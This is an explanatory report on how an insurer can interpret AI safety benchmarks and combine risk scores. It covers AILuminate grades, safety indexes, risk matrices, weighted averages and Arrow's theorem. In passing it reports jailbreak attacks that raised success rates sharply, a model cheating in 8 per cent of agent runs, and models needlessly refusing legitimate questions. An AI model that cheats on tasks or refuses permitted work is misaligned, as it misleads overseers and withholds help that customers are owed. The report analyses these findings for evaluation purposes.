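AILuminate is a public test of the safety of general-purpose chat systems. MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics, developed it with the AI Verify Foundation. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025) describes how version 1.0 works, and MLCommons still lists that version as its safety test.

The test covers 12 hazard categories. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Five are non-physical: non-violent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, and privacy. The remaining two, sexual content and specialised advice, are hazards only in some contexts, so a firm can leave them out where they do not apply.

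Contractors wrote 12,000 prompts for the official test, 1,000 for each category. MLCommons keeps them confidential so that developers cannot train their models on them. Some prompts imitate a malicious or vulnerable user who simply asks for something dangerous. Others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and adds a misleading excuse, such as being a safety researcher. Each exchange consists of one prompt and one answer.

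A group of language models then judges whether each answer violates the written standard. To train these judges, MLCommons had three people label each answer in a sample and used the majority label. It keeps the exact judges and the rule for combining their verdicts secret, because a developer who knew them could use them as a filter and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe system. The designers wanted above all to avoid passing dangerous answers, so the judges wrongly mark many acceptable answers as violations, and the published violation rate is probably too high.

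The score is the percentage of answers that violate the standard. To get a grade, MLCommons divides this score by the score of a reference system:

relative ratio = system's percentage of violations ÷ reference system's percentage of violations

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1 per cent of answers violate the standard |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference rate |
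| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | At least 1.5 times but less than 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

The reference is the worse score of the top two "accessible" models, which are relatively open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). At least two of these models therefore always earn a Good or better. MLCommons grades each system in every category and calculates an overall grade from all its answers together. Ghosh and colleagues want the overall grade to help non-specialists with yes-or-no questions such as whether to buy a system, but they warn that the margin of error can span more than one grade.

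MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English results for fifteen systems. Four are rated Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none is rated Excellent. All fifteen use models from 2024, so a buyer in late 2026 will not find the current models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Developers can also prohibit the test or ask MLCommons to omit their results, and the French edition names models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA whose developers did so.

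The grades also do not reflect what a determined attacker could do. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval, whose software repeatedly rewrites an attack to suit the model. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five steps. MLCommons has since released a draft test of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), nearly every system scored worse under these attacks, some by a full grade or more. MLCommons withholds the systems' names in this draft, so buyers cannot use it to choose between them.

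The biggest problem for the insurer is that AILuminate covers few of the risks on the insurer's list. For specialised advice, including financial and legal advice, the judges check for a disclaimer and ignore whether the advice is true. A wrong answer about flood cover would pass if it included a suggestion to consult a professional, and a correct answer without one could fail. The test does not cover bias. It also does not penalise needless refusals, so a model that refused all 12,000 prompts would be rated Excellent. The privacy category is closer to the insurer's concern, but its prompts ask for people's sensitive details from a general chat system that has no access to the insurer's customer records.

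### Relative grades and absolute tolerances

Even on privacy, the insurer could not compare a grade directly with a tolerance, but MLCommons publishes the percentages that separate the grades. In its *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, a report on GPT-4o mini, a grade of Good on privacy means that between 8.6 and 25.7 per cent of answers violate the standard. This implies a reference rate of about 17 per cent, so a model graded Good performs about as well on privacy as a small open model that fails roughly one privacy prompt in six.

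The same grade can also mean different failure rates in different tests. In a report on a demonstration version for Chinese, MLCommons puts the upper limit for Very Good on privacy at 18 per cent. A system that failed 15 per cent of prompts would be Very Good on the Chinese test but only Good on the English one. The Chinese reference system also fails so often that no system can get a Poor in nine of the 12 categories. On privacy, it fails about 36 per cent of the time. A system would have to fail more than three times as often, or 108 per cent of the time, to get a Poor, so one that violated the standard in every answer would be Fair. The Chinese version is unfinished, and MLCommons may well correct this.

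This matters when setting a threshold. If an outside tester graded the insurer's three models on wrong answers with AILuminate's formula, the grades would depend on the tester's choice of reference model, but the expected number of customers losing more than £500 would not.

| Reference model's wrong answers (per cent) | Grade, model A | Grade, model B | Grade, model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Very Good | Very Good | Very Good |
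| 6 | Good | Good | Very Good |
| 2 | Fair | Fair | Good |
| 1 | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| **Expected losses a year, whatever the reference** | **16** | **18** | **6** |

With a reference of 12 per cent, a model that got 6 per cent of questions wrong would also be Very Good, but it would cause 24 losses a year, above the tolerance of 20. With a reference of 1 per cent, models A and B would be Poor even though both meet the tolerance. If a board wrote "we use only models graded Good or better", the number of customers it allowed to lose money would change as other people's models improved.

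AILuminate's judges flag too many answers as unsafe for every system, including the reference, so much of the error cancels out when MLCommons divides one score by the other to produce a relative grade. The grades may therefore show which of two systems is safer more reliably than the percentages show how often either one fails. The insurer can use the grades to rank a shortlist, but it also needs to know whether any system on the list is good enough.

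MLCommons (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not specify the measurements a firm would need to show that a model's risk is acceptable. MLCommons plans to fill this gap with a simple risk label for purchasing and governance. If the label keeps the current grades, buyers will still have to look up the percentages behind it.

### Scores that cover several dimensions

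Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026 and describes it in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless ones that it answers, to avoid rewarding a model for refusing everything. It gives more weight to the refusals. The index draws on five evaluations, one of which tests whether the refusals hold up under common attack techniques.

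Artificial Analysis limited the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns. It left out bias and manipulation, which require judgement, and data privacy, which depends on context. Of the insurer's four dimensions, only needless refusals affect the index. The insurer would have to check the refusal rate separately, because two models can have the same index score even if one refuses far more harmless requests than the other.

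Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its 17 benchmarks separate and reports most of its headline results as plain percentages. In November 2026, each attack attempt by Gray Swan had a 5.7 per cent chance of getting help with chemical weapons from Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4 per cent chance from GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Neon also cheated in 8 per cent of its runs on ordinary tasks. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that models differ widely in how they behave as agents, and that open-weight models do worst.

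A buyer can compare such percentages with their own limit. But Gray Swan says it covers misuse, safeguards and the behaviour of agents. Those topics do not include how often a model is wrong about an insurance policy or whether it serves some customers worse than others. The rate of cheating would become relevant if the insurer let its assistant pay claims.

Security vendors also sell or advertise combined scores. Enkrypt AI's *LLM Safety Leaderboard* gives the formulas for two. The company runs five sets of attacks, which try to elicit bias, harmful content, toxic language, help with weapons of mass destruction, and insecure computer code. The first score averages the attacks' success rates and converts the result into a rating from 0 to 5, where 5 is safest. The second weights the five results according to a published ranking of security risks. Insecure code gets 18 of the 65 points of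 weight, or more than a quarter. The insurer's assistant writes no code, but a tendency to produce insecure code would still lower an otherwise suitable model's score.

### What arithmetic a score allows

The insurer could not have calculated its expected losses from a grade or a mark out of five, because different scales permit different arithmetic.

| Scale | What the numbers mean | Permitted arithmetic | Example |
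|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Ranking, counting, finding the median | AILuminate grades, expert marks from 1 to 5 |
| Interval | Equal steps, but an arbitrary zero | Also subtracting and averaging | Enkrypt AI's rating from 0 to 5 |
| Ratio | Equal steps and a true zero | Also multiplying and forming ratios | Failure rates, attack success rates, cost of an attack |

On an *ordinal* scale, a 4 is worse than a 3 by an unknown amount, so averages can mislead. Suppose two experts rate the likelihood of a data leak for two models. Both give the first model a 3, while one gives the second model a 1 and the other gives it a 5, so both models average 3. But if marks from 1 to 5 stand for about 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 leaks a year, the same marks average about 10 leaks a year for the first model and about 50 for the second.

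Each point on Enkrypt AI's rating corresponds to the same change of 12.5 percentage points in the average attack success rate, so the rating is an *interval* scale for that rate. Ratios between ratings are still meaningless. Attacks succeed three times as often against a model rated 2 (37.5 per cent) as against a model rated 4 (12.5 per cent), although one rating is twice the other. To compare models by ratio, a buyer can convert the ratings back into percentages.

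Failure rates have a true zero, so they form a *ratio* scale. Attacks succeed 2 per cent of the time on model A and 0.5 per cent of the time on model B, so it is meaningful to say that they succeed four times as often on A. Only ratio-scale scores can go into a formula like the insurer's.

A small difference between two models' success rates can mean a large proportional difference in how often they fail. Stanford HAI notes that most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, and suggests that the tests may no longer be fine-grained enough to separate them. If these scores were simple shares of acceptable answers, the weakest models would fail 10 per cent of the time and the strongest 2 per cent. A firm concerned about harm should compare these failure rates, which differ by a factor of five.

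### From the model to the deployed system

A failure rate with a true zero can still be the wrong number if the testers measured a different system from the one the firm will use. In its English AILuminate results, MLCommons graded Mistral Large 24.11 Fair when testers reached it through the developer's standard interface, and Good when they added an output filter. The smaller Ministral 8B also went from Fair to Good. The grades are so broad that the filter could have removed only a few of the violations or more than 80 per cent of them. MLCommons advises users to consider the grade for the configuration they use.

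The same issue affects comparisons between models. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, which may include safety filters, but runs open models without filters. This is reasonable for its purpose because a malicious user who downloads an open model can leave the filters off. An insurer running the same model would keep them on, so the index may exaggerate how much riskier the open model would be for the insurer.

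Giving a model access to company documents can make its answers more or less accurate. Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, a white paper on finance and insurance, recommends systems that look up passages in approved documents before answering, because they are less likely to invent answers. But an assistant that looks up last year's policy terms can confidently give an outdated answer. Breeden also warns that small changes in the instructions or context can significantly alter what a model writes. If the insurer rewrites its standing instructions to make the assistant friendlier, its old scores may no longer apply.

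Giving a model tools adds risks that a test of its text alone cannot detect. The insurer ran its privacy attacks on the whole assistant because the model on its own has no customer records to leak. If the insurer later connected the assistant to its payment system, a prompt that now only gets a foolish reply might cause the assistant to make a payment.

The customers may also differ from the people the testers had in mind. Stanford HAI reports a test of everyday reasoning in standard Slovenian and in the Cerkno dialect. GPT-5's score fell from 99.8 per cent in the standard language to 88.6 in the dialect, and Mistral Medium 3.1's fell from 90 to 53.2. Each question has two possible answers, so Mistral's model did little better in the dialect than guessing. An insurer with customers in that region would learn little about them from the standard Slovenian score. AILuminate's imagined users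 are also unrepresentative, because they are all malicious or vulnerable, while most of the insurer's customers only want to know about their policy.

### Whether safety tests agree

Published safety ratings of the same model can differ widely. Superagent gives GPT-4o 87 out of 100 for safety and ranks it first, ahead of the newer GPT-5. Lakera's *GPT-4o Risk Report* (2025) assigns it a risk score of 60 per cent, and 0DIN's *GPT-4o* scorecard labels it "High Risk". Its AILuminate grade is Good. These ratings can be compatible because they measure different things. Superagent's score includes factual accuracy as well as resistance to attacks and protection of data, while Lakera's comes from adversarial tests. The vendors may also have tested different versions. But a buyer who read only one of these ratings would probably take it as a measure of the model's overall safety.

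Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, examined whether there is such a thing as safety in general. They gave eight safety benchmarks to 192 language models and analysed the results with a method from educational testing, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together:

probability of a safe answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

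Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of passing.

The eight benchmarks seem to measure more than one underlying quality, so a model that does well on one may not do well on the others. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the abilities of the 134 models with complete results, a single quality explained only 47 per cent of the variation. Three qualities, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, together explained 77 per cent. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a buyer can infer very little about whether a model's answers are true from how strictly it refuses.

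Models that score well on some safety benchmarks tend to score badly on others. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which are both higher for models that refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Their correlations with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which are higher for models that answer harmless requests that look harmful, were between −0.67 and −0.77. This matters to an insurer because its customers have good reasons to ask about arson, theft and violent death. If the insurer chose the model with the best score for refusing harmful requests, it would probably get one that also refuses many legitimate questions, as model B does.

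Benchmarks in the same group may agree partly because similar programs marked the answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the judge that came with each benchmark, and the type of judge differed between their three groups. Language models marked the answers for all four benchmarks in the strictness group. The two benchmarks in the contextual harm group looked for particular strings of text, which can miss a refusal in unusual words. The two in the truthfulness group used other automatic scoring programs. Researchers could measure the judge's effect by having several types of judge mark the same answers. Models may also behave differently in a test than they do with real customers.

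## Combining several risks into one score

A model that reliably refuses harmful requests may still give false answers, so the insurer has good reason to score its four dimensions separately. But it will buy only one assistant, and its board would rather see one number for each model than a table of twelve scores. *Aggregation* means turning scores on several dimensions into one number or grade. Common aggregation rules can lead to different choices of best model from the same test results.

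| Rule | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Multiply each score by a weight, add up, and divide by the sum of the weights | A point on a dimension is always worth the same, and a good score can make up for a bad one |
| Likelihood times impact | Rate how likely and how severe a risk is, and multiply the ratings | The ratings are proportional to real probabilities and real harm |
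| Highest score | Take the worst rating on any dimension | A rating means the same on every dimension, and only the worst one matters |
| Average after rescaling | Set the best candidate on each dimension to 0 and the worst to 1, then average | The distance between the best and worst candidates matters equally on every dimension |

*Compensation* means letting a good score make up for a bad one. Both kinds of average allow it, but the highest-score rule does not.

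### Multiplying likelihood by impact

Teams that follow the UK government's toolkit score each risk from 1 to 25 by multiplying their 1-to-5 ratings for its likelihood and impact. They may also weight the scores to reflect their organisation's risk appetite. For example, the toolkit suggests that a system for internal use may call for less concern about money and more about whether people can contest a decision.

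Multiplying a probability by a loss gives an expected loss. For example, a 10 per cent chance of losing £100,000 is an expected loss of £10,000. But multiplying the toolkit's ratings does not give an expected loss, because the ratings stand for bands of unequal width.

| Rating | Likelihood (per cent) | Financial loss to the organisation | Cost to citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5 ("rare") | Under £10,000 | Under £1,000 |
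| 2 | 5 to 20 | £10,000 to £50,000 | £1,000 to £5,000 |
| 3 | 20 to 50 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £5,000 to £20,000 |
| 4 | 50 to 80 | £200,000 to £1 million | £20,000 to £100,000 |
| 5 | Over 80 ("almost certain") | Over £1 million | Over £100,000 |

These likelihoods could apply to one use of the system, a year or the life of the project, as could the phrase "little chance" in the toolkit's levels of appetite. Suppose the insurer's assistant is at its tolerance of 20 serious losses a year. With 2,000,000 conversations a year, the chance of a loss is 1 in 100,000 per conversation, which is "rare" and gets a 1. The chance of at least one loss in a year is over 99.9 per cent, which is "almost certain" and gets a 5, so the score is five times as high for the same risk.

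The impact rating can change too. A £700 loss to one customer rates 1 on the scale for citizens, but 20 such losses total £14,000, which rates 3. The risk score is then 1 for a single conversation and 15 for a year. If the insurer required senior approval for scores above 10, the need for approval would depend on whether the person filling in the form was rating a single conversation or a year.

Settling this by always using a year would make the scale too coarse. The chance of at least one loss passes 80 per cent when the expected number exceeds about 1.6. Models A, B and C, with 16, 18 and 6 expected losses, would all get a 5 for likelihood, and so would a model that caused 2,000. The rating therefore can't show whether a model is within the tolerance of 20.

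Multiplying the ratings can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a software fault has a 90 per cent chance of costing the insurer £20,000, and a data leak has a 15 per cent chance of costing it £800,000. The fault scores 5 × 2 = 10 and the leak 2 × 4 = 8, so the fault looks more urgent. But the expected loss is £18,000 for the fault and £120,000 for the leak.

A risk can also have several outcomes. The toolkit lets a team either take a weighted average of the outcomes' impact ratings or use the highest one. If a leak is rated 2 for the insurer's finances, 2 for customers and 5 for its reputation, its impact is 3 with equal weights and 5 with the highest rating. Multiplying by a likelihood of 3 gives the leak a score of 9 or 15, depending on the method.

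### Cox's critique of risk matrices

Many organisations plot likelihood against impact on a grid called a *risk matrix*, with cells coloured from green to red. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10 per cent). They can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher. Cox also showed that two people may rate the same risk in opposite ways, because the categories require subjective judgement, and that the ratings alone are not a sound basis for deciding how to spend money on safeguards.

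Cox found that a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random, when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more frequent hazards tend to be less severe. Suppose a matrix has two levels on each side, and rates a hazard as low risk if both frequency and severity are low and as medium risk if only one of them is. Both scales run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5, and every hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with a frequency of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is then a medium risk, although their product is only 0.035. A hazard with a frequency of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 is a low risk, but its product is 0.14, four times as large. Every medium risk in this example is smaller than every low one, so someone who used the matrix to pick the larger of a medium and a low risk would always be wrong, while a coin toss would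 be right half the time.

This pattern is common, partly because organisations work hardest to make their worst hazards rare. The insurer's risks probably follow it too. Wrong answers are frequent and mostly cost customers nothing, while a leak of customer records would be rare and expensive.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the argument on real data. They took twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, used Canadian estimates of how common each was, and rated severity themselves. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, the kind of negative correlation Cox had warned about. Every risk their matrix rated medium was still larger than every risk it rated low, although the largest low risk was about 1,000 times the smallest. They produced a ranking error only after fitting a curve to the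 data and generating four artificial hazards from it. The matrix rated two of these medium, although their products of frequency and severity were smaller than that of a virus it rated low.

Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that the problem is real but had limited practical scope in their data. They would keep risk matrices to start a discussion, as long as the result only informs the decision. They report that Levine had responded to the problem in 2012 by proposing logarithmic scales, in which each step multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor. They also report that Ball and Watt accepted in 2013 that matrices can rank risks wrongly, and stressed that good decisions about resources depend on much more than likelihood and consequence.

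The Canadian result is less reassuring about the toolkit's scales, because Vatanpour and colleagues used tenfold steps for both frequency and severity. Those steps kept very different hazards in separate bands, whereas the toolkit puts every probability from one in a billion to almost one in twenty into a single band. With tenfold steps on both scales, a team should also add the ratings instead of multiplying them. A hazard with ratings of 1 and 5 then has the same expected harm as one with ratings of 3 and 3, and both add up to 6, but their products are 5 and 9.

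### Taking the highest rating

Nvidia uses a different rule for its own AI products. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company rates a model from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and takes the highest of the three as the overall rating. For example, a program that detects objects in a shop gets a 1 for use and a 1 for capabilities. If it runs as an agent that acts without anyone's approval, it gets a 5 for autonomy and therefore a 5 overall, whereas the average would be about 2.3.

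The rating determines how much scrutiny the product gets. At 5 it needs a detailed risk assessment and the approval of an independent committee, and at 4 the head of the business unit can approve it. The highest-rating rule suits this purpose because too high a rating leads at worst to an unnecessary review, while too low a rating could let a dangerous product through. The rule is less useful for choosing between similar products. Nvidia would give any frontier model a 5, because such models have many different undefined capabilities. If an insurer had three such models on its shortlist, all of them would need careful review, and the ratings would not help it decide which one to buy.

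For the detailed assessment, Nvidia goes back to multiplying:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The score ranges from 1 to 64. In an example about disinformation, it falls from 49 to 5 once the team blocks toxic prompts, limits how fast people can use the model and adds a watermark to its output. The 49 must be illustrative, because no combination of the permitted values produces it. A bigger problem is that the formula has no term for the size of the harm. Severity consists of how long the harm lasts and how suddenly it begins, so a sudden and permanent loss of £5 counts as much as one of £5 million. Simkin and colleagues say that the relative level of risk across models and types of risk is far more valuable than the exact quantity of each one. This may be true for engineers deciding what to fix first, but the insurer needs the quantity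 to check it against its tolerance.

### Averaging the insurer's scores

Applied to the insurer's own test scores, these rules pick different models. Lower is better in every row.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3 | 3.75 | 2.5 | C |
| Highest score | 4 | 9 | 5 | A |
| Plain average, with leaks per thousand attacks | 7.5 | 4.9 | 13.8 | B |
| Geometric average | 2.83 | 2.12 | 2.18 | B |
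| Average after rescaling | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.38 | C |

The plain average favours C because C's low scores for wrong answers and refusals make up for its leaks. The highest-score rule favours A because A's worst score is only 4. Having by far the fewest leaks does not help B under this rule, and A would still win if its gap between customer groups doubled from 2 points to 4.

A plain average gives every risk equal weight, though it can look neutral because the weights are not stated. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining statistics into country rankings, warns that equal weights may hide the lack of any better basis for choosing weights. The result also depends on the units. If the insurer reported leaks per thousand attacks instead of per hundred, model C's privacy score would be 50 instead of 5, and C would drop from first place to last, although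 nothing about the models had changed. Even with percentages throughout, an equally weighted average treats a leak in 1 per cent of attacks as if it were as bad as a needless refusal in 1 per cent of ordinary questions, which is not obviously true.

The OECD suggests a geometric average for those who want less compensation. Here, that would be the fourth root of the product of the four scores. The advice assumes that higher scores are better, as they usually are when statisticians rank countries, so one very low score pulls the whole result down. With failure rates, a very low score is a very good one, so the formula increases compensation. Model B's 0.5 for privacy outweighs its 9 for refusals, and a model that never leaked would get a perfect 0 overall even if it answered every question wrongly.

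A weighted average can hide large differences between its components, as it does for the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. A developer that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall, but 75 per cent for governance and 39 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk. The overall score would mislead a customer who cared mainly about whether the developer could measure its risks, because it is higher than the score for that ability.

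### How a losing candidate changes the order

Rescaling removes the problem of units. For each dimension, the insurer calculates:

rescaled score = (model's score − best score) ÷ (worst score − best score)

It then averages the four results. Counting leaks per thousand attacks instead of per hundred no longer affects the average, because the factor of ten cancels out. B beats A on this measure, with a lower score of 0.50 against 0.61.

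Now suppose the insurer tests a fourth model, D, which scores 4 on wrong answers, 2 on leaks, 6 on the group gap and 5 on refusals. Model A equals or beats D on every dimension, so the insurer has no reason to choose D over A. But adding D to the shortlist lowers A's average to 0.41 while B's stays at 0.50, so A now beats B.

| Dimension | A, without D | B, without D | A, with D | B, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
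| Wrong answers | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Privacy leaks | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Group gap | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Needless refusals | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| **Average** | **0.61** | **0.50** | **0.41** | **0.50** |

The difference comes entirely from the group gap. Without D, the gaps range from 1 to 2 points, so A has the largest gap and gets the full penalty of 1, although its gap is only one point larger than B's. D's gap of 6 stretches the range to five points, and the same one-point difference now gives A a penalty of only 0.2. In effect, adding D cuts the weight of each percentage point of group gap to a fifth of what it was, even though the insurer never decided that unequal treatment mattered less.

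This is called *rank reversal*, where adding or removing one option changes the order of two others whose own scores have stayed the same. Here it affects only second place, since C comes first with or without D. But a different losing candidate can change the winner. Suppose the insurer tests model E instead of D, and E scores 10 on wrong answers, 2 on leaks, 10 on the group gap and 20 on refusals. Model A again equals or beats the added model on every risk. E widens every scale except the one for privacy leaks, so leaks now dominate the average. B wins with 0.19, A follows with 0.21, and C falls from first to third with 0.26. A manager who wanted B could therefore get it chosen by adding a model to the shortlist that had no chance of winning.

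The OECD warns that extreme values can distort this kind of rescaling, and that the rescaling can exaggerate small differences, as it did with the group gap before D was added. The insurer can avoid both problems by fixing the ends of each scale before it looks at any candidates. For example, it could divide each model's rate of wrong answers by the 5 per cent threshold it has already derived. Adding a model would then not change the others' scores. But the insurer would need an equally well-founded reference value for each of the other three dimensions, which it does not have yet.

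### Arrow's theorem and rankings of AI models

The insurer could ignore the size of the scores and combine only the models' rankings on each dimension. Rankings have no units and outliers can't distort them, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule for combining rankings has a serious flaw. He was studying how a society could combine its members' preferences. Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied his theorem to AI benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treating each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. In the insurer's case, the four dimensions are the voters.

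With at least three models, one would want a rule that combines rankings to meet these conditions:

- It produces a consistent overall ranking for every possible combination of rankings on the dimensions.
- If every dimension ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single dimension always determines the result.
- The order of two models depends only on how each dimension orders those two. This is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

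Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can meet all four conditions. Many benchmarks rank models by their *win rate*, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins, and this rule violates the last condition. If there are no ties, it gives the insurer the same order as adding up each model's places on the four dimensions. By that count, C has 7 points, B has 8 and A has 9, where fewer is better. The insurer might then add a fourth model that is slightly worse than A on every dimension, but better than B on wrong answers and refusals and better than C on privacy. B's total would rise to 10 and C's to 8, while A's would stay at 9, so A would overtake B, as it did after rescaling.

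This happens in real benchmarks. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 language models by accuracy, speed and length of output on a history test. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind two models it had previously outranked, when they added an older model that was less accurate than all the others. They found such reversals in 44 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

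A rule that compares models two at a time and chooses the one that does better on most dimensions would avoid this, because a third model doesn't affect how the other two compare. But it may not produce a ranking. In formal logic, Gordienko and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Whichever model a buyer picked, another would do better on two of the three measures. The insurer's scores don't form such a cycle, but the rule doesn't rank its models either, because C beats A on three of the four dimensions while B ties with both.

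Cycles are less common than Arrow's theorem might suggest, since the theorem shows only that a rule must fail for some combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues checked almost 200,000 cases, each with a different combination of models, measures and subject, and majority voting gave a consistent ranking in about 94 per cent of them. It did so in every case that combined three measures of accuracy, but in only 81 per cent of those that combined one measure of accuracy with two of efficiency. When there is no consistent ranking, they recommend looking for a model that beats every other. If there is none, the buyer can shortlist the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and choose from it by whatever matters most for the application.

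Zhang and Hardt found the same pattern in experiments on eighteen benchmarks. The more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more easily irrelevant changes altered the overall ranking. This is a problem for the insurer, because its dimensions rank the models very differently. Model B is best on two of them and worst on the other two.

Rankings can, however, be harder to rig than averages. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's 24 tasks a developer would have to include in its training data to bring a model to the top. The median was 22 tasks under the win rate and 13 under the plain average.

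Arrow's theorem does not apply to the plain average of raw scores, because that average uses the size of the differences as well as their order. Adding D or E to the shortlist leaves A at 3, B at 3.75 and C at 2.5. But the insurer then has to decide how much a point on one dimension is worth compared with a point on another, a value judgement it can't avoid by using a voting rule or rescaling the scores.

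### Counting the same risk twice

An average also depends on how finely the tester divides the risks. Suppose the insurer splits its privacy test into attacks that try to get customers' addresses and attacks that try to get their claims histories, and each model scores the same on both. With five dimensions instead of four, the plain averages are 2.8 for A, 3.1 for B and 3.0 for C. A has replaced C as the best model only because privacy now makes up two-fifths of the score instead of a quarter.

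The OECD calls this double counting and describes a common remedy, which is to check how correlated the indicators are and then drop some or reduce their weights. A buyer who averages published safety scores should check, because HarmBench and SORRY-Bench agreed closely in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. Giving each of them the same weight as a single test of truthfulness would count strictness in refusing about twice.

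But a high correlation doesn't prove that two scores measure the same thing. The OECD gives the example of an index of countries' readiness for electronic business. The share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, yet they may represent different aspects of adopting technology and both deserve full weight. The insurer should combine two tests into a single estimate if both measure how often one kind of leak will occur. If a leaked address and a leaked claims history would do separate damage, both belong in the total, even if the models that leak one always leak the other.

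### The case for a single score

Because combining scores can go wrong in so many ways, the insurer might prefer to give the board only the four separate scores. The OECD describes a long-running dispute between people who combine indicators and people who would stop at a good set of separate ones. The latter object mainly that the weights are arbitrary. Those who combine indicators believe that a summary can capture something real and that policymakers pay attention to a single result.

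The case for using a single score to choose a model is fairly strong. A board that meets for a few hours a quarter can't study every test of every system, and the insurer has to pick one model. Whoever picks it will weigh privacy against accuracy somehow. Recording the weights in a spreadsheet, rather than leaving them in a manager's head, lets directors ask why privacy counts for only 25% of the score and check that the manager used the same weights last year.

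But the insurer should also show how far the result depends on the weights, a check the OECD recommends and calls sensitivity analysis. Suppose the insurer uses the plain scores, varies the weight on privacy and divides the rest equally among the other three dimensions. Model C wins as long as privacy has less than about 36 per cent of the weight, A wins between 36 and 50 per cent, and B wins above 50. These ranges give the board something to discuss, which a score of 2.5 for C does not. If the directors agree that privacy should count for between 20 and 30 per cent, they don't need to settle on an exact figure, because C wins throughout that range. If some want 30 per cent and others 45, they need to resolve the disagreement before the insurer signs a contract.

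The separate scores should appear next to the total. In the OECD's example of a technology index, Finland has a total of 74 points and Japan 70, but Finland has only 19 for patents against Japan's 100, and 86 for internet use against Japan's 21. A minister in either country who saw only the total would not know what to improve. Likewise, if the insurer's board saw only the totals, it would see C at the top with 2.5 but would not know that C leaks data in one attack out of twenty, ten times as often as B. The board may want to rule out such a model whatever its average, which requires a veto threshold on privacy in addition to the score.

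## Trading one risk against another

The weights in the board's average determine how many privacy leaks can be offset by better scores elsewhere. The board should know this number before it decides whether to add a veto on privacy.

### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose the insurer adds up each model's four scores, with a weight of 1 each on wrong answers, the group gap and needless refusals, and a weight of *w* on privacy leaks. It then chooses the model with the lowest total.

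- Model A: 4 + 2 + 4 + 2*w* = 10 + 2*w*
- Model B: 4.5 + 1 + 9 + 0.5*w* = 14.5 + 0.5*w*
- Model C: 1.5 + 1.5 + 2 + 5*w* = 5 + 5*w*

If *w* is 2, one percentage point of leaks adds as much to the total as two points of needless refusals, so the insurer would accept up to two more points of refusals to remove one point of leaks.

Moving from C to A removes 3 points of leaks and adds 5 points of other failures, which is worthwhile only if *w* is above 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.67. Moving from A to B removes another 1.5 points of leaks and adds 4.5 points of other failures, which is worthwhile only if *w* is above 3. C is therefore the best choice below 1.67, A between 1.67 and 3, and B above 3. These turning points are the privacy weights of about 36 and 50 per cent from the sensitivity analysis, expressed as rates. A board that has called privacy "important" would presumably reject a *w* of 0, but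 values of 1, 2 and 5 all fit the word, and each leads to a different model.

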